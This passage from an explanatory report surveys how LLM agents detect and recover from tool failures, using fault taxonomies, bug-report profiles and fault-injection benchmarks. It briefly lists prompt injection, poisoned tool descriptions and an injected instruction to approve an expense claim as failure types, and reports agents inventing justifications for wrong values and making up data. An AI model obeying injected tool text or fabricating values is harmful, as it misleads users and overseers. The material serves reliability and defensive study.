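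Such mistakes are common when a model translates a problem for an exact tool. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) studies models that wrote formal versions of problems for other programs to solve. In constraint problems, where a solver looks for values that satisfy a list of conditions, 39.1% of the failed first attempts still ran and produced an outcome, but for the wrong problem. In planning problems, every failed first attempt by the two hosted models ran without errors. The solver may be working correctly then, and testing it more thoroughly would not help.

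A wrong argument does more damage if the tool accepts it. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, a 2026 study of 13 models, replaced a single argument with a wrong one that still satisfied the schema. This raised the agents' error rate by 22.0 percentage points overall, and by 44.7 points when the altered call ran without a problem. A likely reason is that a failed call at least gives the agent a sign that something is wrong.

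### Seven types of wrong value

*V*(*x*) and *C*(*x*) show whether a valid output is wrong, but not in what way. For RITE, Zhang, Lin and colleagues derived seven error types from 15 papers about agent failures, data quality and factual errors. The first three in the table concern the choice of an object or category, and the other four concern an attribute or value. The examples apply them to the expense agent.

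| Type | What the wrong value does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Category sibling drift | Replaces a category with a nearby one at the same level | A hotel bill appears under "meals" instead of "lodging" |
| Category granularity mismatch | Uses a category that is too broad or too narrow | The bill appears under "travel" instead of "lodging" |
| Entity near-duplicate | Refers to a different real thing that is similar | The tool returns the record of another employee with the same name |
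| Profile attribute drift | Refers to the right thing but gives it a wrong attribute | The right employee's record gives Canadian dollars as the payment currency instead of US dollars |
| Numeric bucket shift | Moves a number or interval to a neighbouring valid range | A bill in the 250–300 dollar band appears in the 200–250 band |
| Semantic synonym drift | Uses similar words with a different business meaning | A card payment is "authorised" instead of "settled" |
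| Temporal staleness | Reuses a value that used to be correct | The tool converts at yesterday's rate of 1.09 |

The types are not always clearly separate. In one of RITE's examples, most of the videos that a person watches are about local football, and one of them brings up fan tokens that run on a blockchain. After an update, the profile tool describes the user's interest as "blockchain" instead of "local sports". By the definitions, this looks like a wrong attribute of the right user, but Zhang, Lin and colleagues also use it to illustrate category errors.

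The types do not cover every wrong-but-valid output either. RITE accepts only plausible values and counts a plainly out-of-range number as an explicit failure. This rule excludes the hotel bill of 26400, although that number satisfies the schema and comes without a warning. A list that stops after 50 of 73 claims fits none of the types, because each item on it may be correct.

RITE also records where the wrong value enters. In 147 of its 167 cases, it enters through a tool's result, and in the other 20 through the arguments of a later call. The same type of error can therefore be a tool failure in one case and a wrongly framed call in another.

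How easily an agent can detect an error depends more on what other information it has than on the type of error. The word "blockchain" looks normal by itself and is suspicious only when compared with the user's viewing history. In another RITE case, a tool returned a time window that began and ended 140 seconds too late. Both times were plausible, but the task stated the correct ones, so the agent only had to compare them with the tool's output.

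Zhang, Lin and colleagues defined temporal staleness but did not test it, because an agent needs earlier values or dated evidence to recognise a stale value, and the agents in the benchmark had neither. An agent that receives a rate of 1.09 without a date cannot tell whether it is today's rate or yesterday's. A test would then measure whether the agent was suspicious in general, not whether it could recognise this error.

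A currency tool with an old stored rate would keep returning 261.60 until the next refresh. RITE, by contrast, injects errors so that a repeated call to the same tool can return the correct value. Its main finding, that wrong values roughly halved the agents' success, therefore does not cover the failure that started with the missed refresh.

This gap is in the agents' evidence, which a supplier can change. Powell distinguishes the data in a message from its metadata, which include when the data were created. If the currency tool returned the date of its rate, the agent could see that 1.09 was a day old. But Powell lists the creation time as something that can also be wrong. If the tool put today's date on yesterday's rate, the agent would again have no evidence that the rate was old.

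### Is any of this new?

One could object that classical theory already covers everything here. Engineers dealt with undetected wrong values and inadequate specifications long before there were language models, and they even have a formula for the wrong values. Procter and Feiler (2018), in *The AADL Error Library*, describe a catalogue of error types that belongs to an international standard for modelling systems, including safety-critical ones. In this catalogue, a value error occurs if

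*v*ᵢ ∉ *V*ᵢ

where *v*ᵢ is the value that a component delivers and *V*ᵢ is the set of correct values. Despite the letter, *V*ᵢ corresponds to *C*(*x*) here.

Procter and Feiler also distinguish detectable errors, which a system can find with the information available to it, from undetectable ones, which only a hypothetical "perfect observer" who knows the whole specification would notice. Powell divides value failures along a line close to the boundary of *V*(*x*). He separates values outside an agreed code, which a receiver can recognise as wrong, from arbitrary values, which may look normal.

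Whether an agent's error counts as detectable can depend on the definition used. The Software Engineering Institute's guide to the same catalogue (2016) requires that a detectable error be recognisable from the value itself, as when a number is out of range. Its example of an undetectable error is a rounding error in a value that stays within range. Suppose the agent receives 261.60 but also has a card statement showing 264.00. The value looks normal by itself, but the agent has enough information to question it. This error fits neither of the 2016 definitions well, whereas Procter and Feiler would call it detectable because they count all available information.

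The objection is right that wrong-but-valid outputs need no new class. The 2004 taxonomy already counts people as users, so even a user who reads free text is not new. A clerk who copied an old exchange rate from a printed list had much the same problem as the expense agent.

Procter and Feiler's formula takes the set of correct values, *C*(*x*), as given. That is reasonable for a temperature sensor, because an engineer can specify its range and tolerance in advance, once for all readings. But an agent receives its tasks in ordinary language while it is running, so *C*(*x*) may differ from one call to the next, and the tool's supplier does not see the task.

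Free text also makes *V*(*x*) much larger, because any text is valid if the schema only requires text. A conventional program that needs a number usually stops when it finds something else, which acts as a check even if nobody intended one. But a language model can continue with almost any text, such as the stored error message that led to the invented crisis in Wu's system.

Wu sorted eight weeks of incidents into five classes of silent failure and considered only one, chains of plausible fabrication, specific to "systems that speak". This partly supports the objection, because the other four classes could occur in ordinary software. But Wu's experience also shows how hard it is to specify correctness in advance. Thousands of tests and hundreds of other checks prevented none of the new kinds of incident, although they stopped 87% from recurring. The best detector was a person who read the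 system's output. These observations come from a single system, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

Because a model is flexible, it can handle a renamed field, and it can also identify "blockchain" as an odd interest for somebody who watches local football, without a rule for that case. So a model may accept more kinds of wrong output than a conventional program does, but it can also use more evidence to check them.

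The list of classes can therefore stay as it is, but a fault model for an agent's tools should also specify who decides what is correct for the task and what evidence the agent will have when the result arrives.

### How to classify a bad tool result

A developer who has the task, the call, the result and the tool's description can classify a bad result by answering these questions in order:

1. Did a result arrive in time? If not, the failure is a crash, an omission or a timing failure.
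2. Did the result report a problem? If so, the failure is signalled, unless the report was a false alarm or a justified refusal.
3. Does the result satisfy the output schema? If not, it is a content failure that the client can catch.
4. Did the call ask for what the task needed? If not, the failure is the agent's, although a poor tool description may have contributed to it.
5. Can anybody say which results would have been correct? If not, correctness is undefined, and the developer has to agree on at least a partial rule with the people who use the result before going on.
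6. Is the result correct by that standard? If so, the tool has not failed.
7. Does the result comply with the tool's description? If so, there is a specification fault. If not, it is an ordinary value failure.

For a wrong-but-valid output, the developer should also record what evidence would have exposed the error and whether the agent had that evidence or could have obtained it. The developer should use the procedure after the event, because an agent often cannot answer question 6 while working.

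| Result | What happened | Deciding question | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 218.18 | The agent swapped the two currencies | 4 | Agent's failure |
| 218.18 | The tool divided by the rate | 7 | Value failure |
| 261.60 | The description promises today's rate | 7 | Value failure |
| 261.60 | The description promises the most recent stored rate | 7 | Specification fault |
| Empty list of claims | The agent searched for "reimbursed", which only the prose description rules out | 4 | Agent's failure, with a specification fault behind it |
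| A ranking of hotels | The employee dislikes the first hotel, and nobody had said what "best" meant | 5 | Correctness undefined |

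## Which failures do published fault models for agent tools include, and how common are they?

Several research groups have published lists of tool failures for testing agents. They use fault injection, in which a program between the agent and its tools deliberately delays, blocks or changes some of the replies. A developer who needs a fault model for a tool could start from one of these lists, but a list helps only if it includes the failures that the tool really has. Finding out how common each failure is takes much more work than thinking of it.

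### Five fault lists in classical terms

Four of the five lists come from Iannillo and colleagues, Mazumder and Lia, Zhang and colleagues, and *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*. The fifth comes from *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), a set of simulated tasks such as booking flights and handling customer complaints. The table sorts the 42 entries from all five lists by what reaches the agent.

| Classical description | Iannillo and colleagues | Gupta | Mazumder and Lia | *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* | Zhang and colleagues |
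|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission, no message | Silent drop | – | – | – | – |
| Late or missing answer, reported as an error | – | Transient timeout, connection reset | Timeout | Timeout | Timeout between agents |
| Late timing failure | Delayed response | High latency | – | – | Tool latency, latency between agents |
| Signalled content failure | Explicit error | Soft and hard rate limits | API error, permission denied | Missing tool, schema drift | Tool failure |
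| Unsignalled content failure, unexpected form | Invalid output | Partial response, schema drift | Schema drift | – | – |
| Wrong-but-valid output | Minor mistake, incorrect output | Stale data, empty response | Stale data, contradiction, wrong answer, silent empty result, false claim | Silent corruption | Output corruption, call sent to the wrong tool |
| Malicious instructions | – | – | Prompt injection, poisoned tool description, data theft | – | – |
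| Not a failure of one tool | – | Cascading failure | – | – | Endless loop, task sent to the wrong agent, oversized context, bypassed guardrail |

Some of these translations are approximate because the tool may not have failed. A rate limit may be correct service. Gupta gives "no results" as a realistic source of an empty response, and an empty response is correct when there are no results.

All five lists include explicit errors, late or missing answers, and at least one kind of output that is valid but wrong. Three include schema drift, but the term means something different in each. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, the tool rejects a call because it no longer recognises an argument, so the agent gets an error message. Mazumder and Lia rename or remove a field, and the agent has to detect the mismatch itself. Gupta uses the term for a mismatch between two versions of an API.

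"Wrong value" also covers errors of very different sizes. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* changes numbers by 20 to 60 percent. At that size, the correct hotel bill of 264.00 dollars would become less than 211.20 or more than 316.80. An agent that knows only the rough exchange rate could reject all of these amounts, but not 261.60, which is less than one percent too low. A developer who tests only with large errors may therefore overestimate how well an agent would notice a stale rate.

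None of the lists includes a tool that loses its state, a page that the tool reads too early, or a false alarm, such as an error message after the tool has already filed the claim. Only Mazumder and Lia include answers that disagree, but these come from two different tools, so they are not an inconsistent failure in the 2004 sense. Convenience partly explains these gaps. A program between the agent and the tool can easily rewrite one reply, but to imitate a lost sandbox it would have to keep every later reply consistent with the loss. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* deliberately leaves the tool's state intact so that the agent can always recover.

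The lists also differ in how persistent the failures are. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* injects one failure per run, and Mazumder and Lia change a single response, so a retry can get a good answer. Gupta records whether a retry can succeed for each failure. Only Iannillo and colleagues combine each failure with the three usual kinds of persistence. In their profile, every failure applies to all tools, so a permanent error leaves the agent without a working alternative.

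Gupta also chooses how often each failure occurs, but gives no measurements to support the choice. In the medium setting, 17.5% of calls fail, and 15% of those failures are stale data. The light and heavy settings contain no stale data, so an agent could pass the heavy setting without encountering the failure that produces 261.60.

### A fault profile from bug reports

Iannillo and colleagues took their proportions from reported incidents instead. They worked in six steps:

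1. In September 2025 they collected 1,774 active public repositories of MCP servers from two online directories.
2. From each repository they took up to 200 recent issues (bug reports and requests) and pull requests (proposed changes to the code). They joined all the comments and code changes that belonged to an item into one text, in order of time. This gave 103,166 threads.
3. They sorted the threads by keywords and removed duplicates, build problems and threads in other languages than English. This left 57,240 threads.
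4. The language model GPT-4o assigned each thread a failure mode and a persistence, or classified it as no failure.
5. Two senior researchers independently labelled a sample of 117 threads, and a third settled their disagreements.
6. For each combination of mode and persistence, they divided the number of threads by the total to get the probability of injecting it.

GPT-4o classified 42,411 threads as no failure. Another 1,005 had no clear mode or no clear persistence, which left 13,824 for the profile.

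| Failure mode | Permanent | Intermittent | Transient | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 9,075 | 669 | 97 | 9,841 | 71.2% |
| Incorrect output | 1,733 | 155 | 1 | 1,889 | 13.7% |
| Silent drop | 963 | 167 | 4 | 1,134 | 8.2% |
| Invalid output | 511 | 47 | 1 | 559 | 4.0% |
| Delayed response | 157 | 51 | 1 | 209 | 1.5% |
| Minor mistake | 177 | 15 | 0 | 192 | 1.4% |
| Total | 12,616 | 1,104 | 104 | 13,824 | 100% |

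Signalled failures thus make up 71.2% of the profile, unsignalled content failures 19.1% and timing failures 9.7%. The 19.1% includes invalid outputs, which a schema check can catch. Excluding these leaves 15.1% for outputs that are valid but wrong. Permanent failures account for 91.3% of the profile, intermittent ones for 8.0% and transient ones for less than 1%.

The human check gives these figures only limited support. Iannillo and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 for the failure mode and 0.80 for persistence. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.) Their wording suggests that these values compare the two researchers with each other. If so, they show that people can apply the categories consistently, but not how often GPT-4o applied them correctly.

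The sample also contained at most five threads from each combination of mode and persistence, so only five of its 117 threads came from the 42,411 that GPT-4o had classified as no failure. If 5% of those 42,411 did describe failures, the profile would lack about 2,100 failures, more than all its incorrect outputs, but a random five would contain none of them 77% of the time. The keyword step may also have missed failures. Duplicates, build problems and foreign-language threads account for only 7,055 of the 45,926 threads that dropped out, so the keywords presumably removed most of the rest.

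### Why shares of reports are not failure rates

People report failures that last and that they can reproduce. If a connection drops once and the next call works, hardly anyone opens an issue about it. The 15.1% covers only the wrong-but-valid outputs that somebody noticed and reported. The number that went unnoticed is unknown and could be large.

The mix of failures in user reports can differ greatly from the mix in actual calls. In an invented example, the currency tool handles 10,000 calls in a month. The connection drops on 50 of them, and a bug makes the tool reject Danish kroner on another 10. The only user report is about the bug, so all the reported failures are permanent, but 50 of the 60 failed calls (83%) were transient. If the tool also used an old exchange rate for a day, it might have returned 300 wrong amounts that appear in neither the reports nor the count of failed calls.

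Even for the same profile, the shares change when one counts calls. Permanent incorrect outputs make up 12.5% of the profile but 28.9% of the failures that Iannillo and colleagues injected, partly because agents kept calling a tool whose wrong answers looked like successes. Only 9 of the 1,905 injected failures were transient or intermittent, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about those types.

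Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge the bias in the reports and call the result a "stress profile", not a set of operational rates. They argue that its shape is realistic because 61.4% of 520 software faults in 18 NASA space missions were of the kind that reappears reliably under the same conditions. This gives some support for a large share of lasting failures, but 61.4% is well below the profile's 91.3%. The profile is best used to check whether an agent copes with lasting errors, and is a poor basis for estimating how often a tool will fail or for deciding that transient failures are too rare to handle.

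### Measurements of live tools

Some researchers have tested live tools, mostly by checking whether a server responds. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from 7,258 that users install on their own machines. Of these, 195 (48.8%) completed the opening exchange with a client, 150 (37.5%) failed it, 53 needed credentials and 2 were no longer available. Afsar tried each server only once, so some failures may have been transient. In the same test, 16 of 24 hand-picked servers (66.7%) succeeded, which suggests that surveys of well-known servers overstate the share of all servers that work.

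Many remote servers stop working within days or months. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,869 servers on the hosting platform Smithery every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. The main causes were the HTTP errors "bad request" and "internal server error", which are signalled failures. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 193 of 464 servers on the open internet (41.6%) were unreachable about three days after an earlier test. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) connected to 76 of 179 listed servers (42.5%) within five seconds.

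These percentages depend heavily on the sample. In Sohail's study, 69.0% of the servers from the official MCP registry accepted a connection, compared with only 37.3% of those from Smithery. Many of the unreachable servers were probably experiments that their owners had abandoned or switched off, and a deliberate shutdown isn't a failure in the 2004 sense. A company that pays for a maintained currency service should expect much better availability. But servers that never answer are common for a developer who lets an agent pick tools from a public registry.

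In Sohail's survey, 65 of the 76 servers that accepted a connection were on Cloudflare's network, so an outage there could disable an agent's currency tool and its replacement at the same time.

Tools that keep running also change. Liu and colleagues compared the published versions of 515 servers and found that 32.5% of the tools in the initial versions were later altered and 22.1% were withdrawn. This supports including schema drift and missing tools on the fault lists, although many of the alterations only reworded a description. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reports that rate limits and schema mismatches occur without fault injection in MCP-Atlas, a benchmark that uses production servers.

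Older benchmarks had the same problem. *StableToolBench* (2024) tested the APIs in ToolBench, a large collection of real APIs, and only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. Its successor, *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025), simulates more than 7,000 APIs. Simulation makes scores comparable from year to year, but removes the failures an agent would meet in practice.

For web pages, the nearest thing to a failure rate is the share of test tasks that stop working. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) found that 47% of the web tasks it analysed were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. The share is lower for WebVoyager, a popular set of 643 tasks on live websites. *RMSWeb* (2026) left out 55 tasks as outdated beyond repair, and *Back to Basics* (2026) left out 107, some because the websites blocked the researchers' network. But *RMSWeb* followed a selection made by the company Browser Use, and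 *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) argues that many of the tasks Browser Use excluded as impossible were merely difficult.

*WebFovea* (2026) separates the causes more clearly. Of 100 tasks, 16 were on sites that the researchers' network could not reach. In 13, the reference answer no longer matched the site or used a different definition, such as global warming potential over 100 years instead of 20. In those 13, the website may have been correct and the test wrong, so counting them as tool failures could produce false alarms.

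Fewer papers report failure rates per call, and these rates mix the tool's failures with the agent's mistakes. In *EmailBench* (2026), a test of office tasks, 4 of 1,170 calls by Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 failed (0.3%), compared with 24 of 743 by a version of GPT-5.4 (3.2%). Both models used the same tools, so the difference probably comes largely from the calls they made. *BankerToolBench* (2026) reports error rates of 0.3% for file operations, 5.2% for a tool that searches US company filings and 11.0% for commands that the model writes itself. The filings tool needs a series of complicated identifiers, which an agent can easily get wrong.

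Both studies count only failures that show up as errors or as another recognisable sign, such as an empty return value after a change. None of these measurements checks whether live tools return correct values. Researchers also have good reasons not to provoke some failures on other people's servers. Mehan, for example, did not try to create any records, so could not observe a tool that completes only part of an action. The published figures therefore mostly cover servers that are down and calls that return errors, and give almost no information about how often a working currency tool returns a wrong value such as 261.60.

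### A fault model for the currency tool

A developer can still write down which failures to expect. The entry below assumes that the tool should convert an amount at the rate the bank publishes that day and answer within ten seconds. It also assumes that the accounts department decides which published rate counts. Scope means the calls or users that a failure affects. The last column gives the evidence that the agent, or the software around it, could use to notice the failure.

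| What happens | Domain | Signalling | Persistence | Scope | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The server stops | Halt | Unsignalled by the tool | Permanent | All calls | Repeated calls get no answer |
| The network loses a reply | Halt | Unsignalled by the tool | Transient | One call | The next call works |
| The server is busy and answers after four minutes | Late timing | Unsignalled | Intermittent | All calls at busy times | The client's record of how long calls take |
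| The bank's feed is down | Content | Signalled | Until the feed returns | All conversions | `isError` and the message |
| The supplier renames `amount` to `total` | Content | Unsignalled by the tool | Permanent | All conversions | The client's check against the output schema |
| The midnight refresh does not run: 261.60 | Content | Unsignalled | Until the next refresh | All conversions that day | The date of the rate, or a card statement |
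| The tool reads the bank's page before the new rate appears: 261.60 | Content | Unsignalled | Intermittent | Calls when the page loads slowly | The date of the rate |
| The server restarts with an old built-in rate: 252.00 | Content | Unsignalled | Until the next refresh | All conversions | The date of the rate |
| The tool divides by the rate: 218.18 | Content | Unsignalled | Permanent | All conversions | The amount is below 240, though a euro is worth more than a dollar |
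| One of three machines holds an old rate | Content, inconsistent between users | Unsignalled | Intermittent | About one call in three | Two calls give different amounts for the same day |
| The conversion works, but the tool reports an error because its log is full | No failure | False alarm | Until someone clears the log | All conversions | The reply contains an amount as well as the error flag |
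| An attacker adds an instruction to approve the claim | Content, malicious | Unsignalled | Until someone removes it | Any agent that reads the reply | Text where the schema allows only an amount and a currency |

Three of the rows rely on the date of the rate, which the tool does not currently return. Unless the supplier adds the date, the developer should record these failures as ones the agent cannot detect from the tool's reply.

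The table has no frequency column because the published shares don't provide the frequencies it would need. The developer can get the rates of late answers and explicit errors from the client's log. To estimate the rate of wrong amounts, somebody has to compare a random sample of results with the bank's published rates. If 300 independent results contain no mistake, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of results are wrong, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The results must come from many days, because a missed refresh spoils every conversion until the next refresh, and 300 results from a single day would test only one refresh.

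## What do agents do when a tool fails in each way?

A fault model specifies how a tool may fail, but the damage also depends on how the agent responds. If the bank's feed is down and the currency tool reports this, the agent can wait, try another tool or tell the employee it has no rate. If the tool returns 261.60 instead of 264.00, the agent can do none of this until it notices something is wrong. Researchers have injected both kinds of failure into agents' tool calls since 2024. They consistently find that agents handle error messages better than plausible wrong values, but their results seem to conflict on how much harm the wrong values do.

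### Noticing a failure

In an early experiment, Sun and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, simple equations along with a calculator's result in which they had changed a digit, the magnitude or the sign. The models tended to copy the wrong result and invent a justification for it, and their accuracy was as much as 47% lower than without a calculator.

The models did better when they only had to accept or reject a result. The larger models could reject most wrong results, even for equations they could not solve. The number of changed characters predicted rejection better than the size of the numerical error did. A model might therefore accept 26400 as correct, which is a hundred times too high but differs from the right answer, 264.00, only by a decimal point.

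In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Obada Kraishan studied longer tasks, in which the agent has to notice the failure while carrying out a plan. The tasks came from a benchmark with simulated services, such as a file system and a trading account, whose state changes when the agent acts. Six models attempted 24 tasks with either no fault or one of four faults, for a total of 1,920 trials. Kraishan excluded 226 of these because the agent never triggered the fault. Another language model, which was not told whether there was a fault, judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

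| What the tool did | Trials in which the agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|
| Reported a timeout | 91.6% |
| Reported that the tool was unavailable | 91.2% |
| Rejected an argument as unknown | 91.2% |
| Returned a plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| Worked normally | 26.8% |

Agents noticed the three explicit errors almost equally often (91.3% overall), even though the errors require different responses. Agents also reported a problem in about a quarter of the trials where the call had succeeded (last row), so some of the reactions to wrong values, which occurred in 58.8% of trials, may also have had nothing to do with the value. Compared with this baseline, a wrong value raised the rate by 32.0 percentage points and an explicit error by 64.5.

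Kraishan compared models that reason at length before they answer with ordinary models from the same family. The three pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and V3, and two versions of Qwen3. The reasoning models noticed failures 9.3 points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups recovered about equally well.

Kraishan suggests that the extra reasoning helps a model think of another course of action more than it helps the model check a value. The measurement method could also be part of the explanation, because the judge saw only what the agent wrote. A model that noticed a problem in its private reasoning but didn't mention it would have counted as not noticing. The difference in noticing was clear for Qwen3, less certain for Claude and statistically indistinguishable from zero for DeepSeek, so it may not be a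 general property of reasoning models.

### From noticing to a correct answer

An agent that distrusts 261.60 still has to find the right amount and use it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues test this whole process in RITE, their e-commerce benchmark. They recorded real workflows, stopped each recording at a chosen value, and let an agent continue from there. The agent received the correct value, a plausible wrong one or an open failure, such as an error message. Everything before that point was the same, so differences in the outcome come from what the agent received. There were 167 such points with three versions of each, which made 501 cases per model.

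| What the agent received | Success, range across ten models | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 71.6–82.7% | 76.5% | 71.6% |
| Open failure | 50.7–56.4% | 50.7% | 52.6% |
| Plausible wrong value | 27.7–40.3% | 40.3% | 36.3% |

Wrong values roughly halved success, and every model did worse with them than with open failures. The agents went wrong at three stages.

In RITE, agents noticed between 20.8% and 33.6% of the wrong values, depending on the model. This is much lower than Kraishan's 58.8%, but RITE uses a stricter definition. It counts an error as noticed only if the agent identifies a problem and then acts on it, for example by calling the tool again.

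**Refetching.** When a tool returned a wrong value, the agent called that tool again in only 147 of 1,575 runs. Agents that noticed the error completed the task 65.5% of the time when they refetched the value and 38.7% of the time when they did not. The agents chose whether to refetch, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

Of the 147 refetches, 87 returned the original correct value and 60 returned something that matched neither the correct nor the wrong value. About a third of the agents that noticed the error and refetched the value still failed the task.

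This happened with the time window that was 140 seconds too late. The task was to find the last comment in a section of a live video. Qwen3.6-35B called the tool again, received the correct window and fetched the right comments. Then another tool returned no information about the video's sections, so the model made up a ten-minute window and chose the wrong comment.

Another agent, GLM-5.2, never questioned the wrong value its tool returned. A man had spent a long time reading an article about stocks, but the tool reported the article's category as "Pet/Cat". The agent checked summaries of the videos he had watched, which covered comedy and daily life but mentioned neither finance nor pets. It took the absence of finance as confirmation that he liked pets, and recommended canned cat food and litter boxes.

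Agents noticed wrong numbers more often than any other type of error, in 34.2% of cases, but completed only 22.4% of those tasks. A developer therefore cannot assume that an agent that often notices wrong amounts will also file correct claims.

The final answer alone does not show which stage went wrong. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, lists three possibilities: the agent accepted the first result, checked it against more bad evidence, or obtained a correction and still chose the wrong conclusion. A reminder to check might help in the first case, but the second requires better evidence.

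### How much harm does a wrong value do?

In Kraishan's experiment, wrong values barely affected the outcome. Agents reached the expected final state in 60.4% of trials with a wrong value, compared with 63.3% of fault-free runs. The second figure is the share of fault-free runs that ended in the same state as another fault-free run, and it is low because the same model often does a task differently the second time. Only an unavailable tool clearly lowered the share of trials that reached the expected state, to 39.9%. The small effect of wrong values seems to contradict RITE, where they roughly halved success.

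The two experiments measured different things. Kraishan compared the state of the simulated services at the end of the task, while Zhang, Lin and colleagues judged the agent's final answer. Suppose the currency tool returns 261.60 for the hotel bill, and the agent believes it:

| The employee's request | What the agent does | State of the claims system | Answer to the employee |
|---|---|---|---|
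| "What is the bill in dollars?" | Reports 261.60 | As it should be | Wrong |
| "File a claim for the bill." | Enters 261.60 in the claim | Wrong | Wrong |

The agent fails only the second task by Kraishan's measure, but fails both by RITE's. Kraishan gives the same reason for the small effect, which is that a wrong value that an agent only reads changes what it reports but not what it does to the environment.

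The experiments also differed in which values they changed. Kraishan's software altered the result of the first suitable call after a set point in the task, whether or not a later step needed it. For RITE, Zhang, Lin and colleagues selected values that later steps used and wrote the questions so that the correct and wrong values should lead to different answers, so most of RITE's errors matter to the final answer.

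*PlanBench-XL* gives evidence of how the harm spreads when later steps do use the result. When a tool returned a plausible wrong value, agents passed it on to later calls. They never used the error message from an explicit failure as an argument in a later call, although some kept searching for tools that could use the missing output. An error message thus stops bad data from spreading, even if the agent then struggles to find another way.

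The results are compatible, but neither experiment measures the average harm of a wrong value in ordinary use. Many tool results in a long task have no effect on the final state, and Kraishan's figures include these. Because two fault-free runs agree so rarely, his experiment could also have missed a modest effect. RITE is closer to an expense agent's situation, since the amount in a claim comes directly from the currency tool. But RITE's errors, unlike a stale stored rate, can disappear when the agent calls the tool again.

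### When the tool reports the error

An error message makes the failure obvious, but the agent still has to decide whether to retry, switch to another tool or give up. The right choice depends on how long the failure will last.

Agents cope well with brief failures. Gupta gave agents 20 simulated tasks and injected one kind of fault at a time. The agents completed 98.75% of the runs with timeouts, 97.5% with partial responses and 93.75% with rate limits. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, because agents sometimes abandoned the task instead of retrying. But each kind of fault was tested in only 80 runs, so the gap between timeouts and rate limits is only four runs.

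Gupta also compared a simple agent, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls, with one that also writes reflections on its failures. The simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults and the reflecting agent from 35 of 52. The samples are too small to show that reflection hurts, but the results give no sign that it helps.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) varied how long the failure lasted as well as whether the tool reported it. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks that use 270 simulated tools. An agent recovers if it successfully retries after a transient failure, finds another route after a permanent one, or stops when there is no other route. The table shows the average recovery rates of nine models warned about tool failures.

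| | Transient failure | Permanent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Plausible wrong value | 27.7% | 17.6% |

Agents recovered from permanent explicit errors less than half as often as from transient ones. Agents may therefore struggle to plan around a tool failure even when they receive an error signal. Recovery was easiest in tasks with a simple substitute for the failed tool, and harder in tasks with no alternative or with many interacting alternatives.

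Iannillo and colleagues found a much larger loss with the fault profile they had built from bug reports. They ran 25 tasks three times with each combination of two models and three agent frameworks. They repeated this under three conditions, for a total of 1,350 runs: without their fault-injection software, with the software passing every result through unchanged, and with faults. A language model scored the results out of ten, and the average score for task completion fell from 8.08 without faults to 3.23 with them. Depending on the model and framework, 88–97% of the runs with faults still ended with an answer, so the usual outcome was a poor answer.

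This result is consistent with the evidence that agents notice explicit errors. Most of the faults the agents met were explicit errors, and permanent explicit errors alone made up 59.5% of all faults. The permanent errors disabled every tool, so an agent could recognise the failure at once and still have no way to get the data. The scoring also gave no credit for being honest about the failure. One agent told the user that its map tool was unavailable and offered to try a different approach, but scored zero on every measure.

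In the runs that Iannillo and colleagues describe in detail, though, agents typically treated permanent failures as temporary and repeated the call with slightly different arguments. In one run, the model wrote that it might be unable to get the data and might stop, but it kept trying until it ran out of turns.

The framework also affected what agents did after an error. Agents in the framework that makes a new plan every round usually switched to another tool, while agents in the other two more often stopped calling tools and answered in text. LangChain's agents lost the least quality, but the statistical evidence for a difference is weak. The planning agents also made more calls and so met more faults, an average of 8.6 per run against 2.3 for LangChain, so it is hard to tell whether LangChain's agents handled errors better or just met fewer of them.

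### Do stronger models cope better?

Iannillo and colleagues tested two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, which have about 20 and 120 billion parameters. When tools failed, the larger model did not keep a greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one. It also finished slightly fewer runs (91.1% against 95.6%), though chance could explain that gap. The experiment found no detectable benefit of size, but its estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage for either model.

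Comparisons across more models suggest that more capable models handle tool failures somewhat better. Among the six open-weight models that Zhu and colleagues tested, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a 17.9-point gain in success without faults, but only a 4.9-point gain in recovery from faults. In RITE, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 kept an average of 51.7% of their normal success rate when they received a wrong value, while the eight open-weight models kept 39.1%.

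| Experiment | Models |
|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues (calculator) | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Command-R, Command-R+, Gemini 1.5 |
| Gupta | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o |
| *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* | Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each in a reasoning and an ordinary version |
| Iannillo and colleagues | gpt-oss-20B, gpt-oss-120B |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and six open-weight models |
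| Zhang, Lin and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and eight open-weight models |

Stronger models than these now exist and may notice more errors, so the percentages should not serve as estimates for a new model. The gap between explicit errors and wrong values is more likely to persist, because it appeared in every model in RITE and ToolMaze, and because a better model may still lack the evidence that would expose a wrong value.

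### Telling an agent to check

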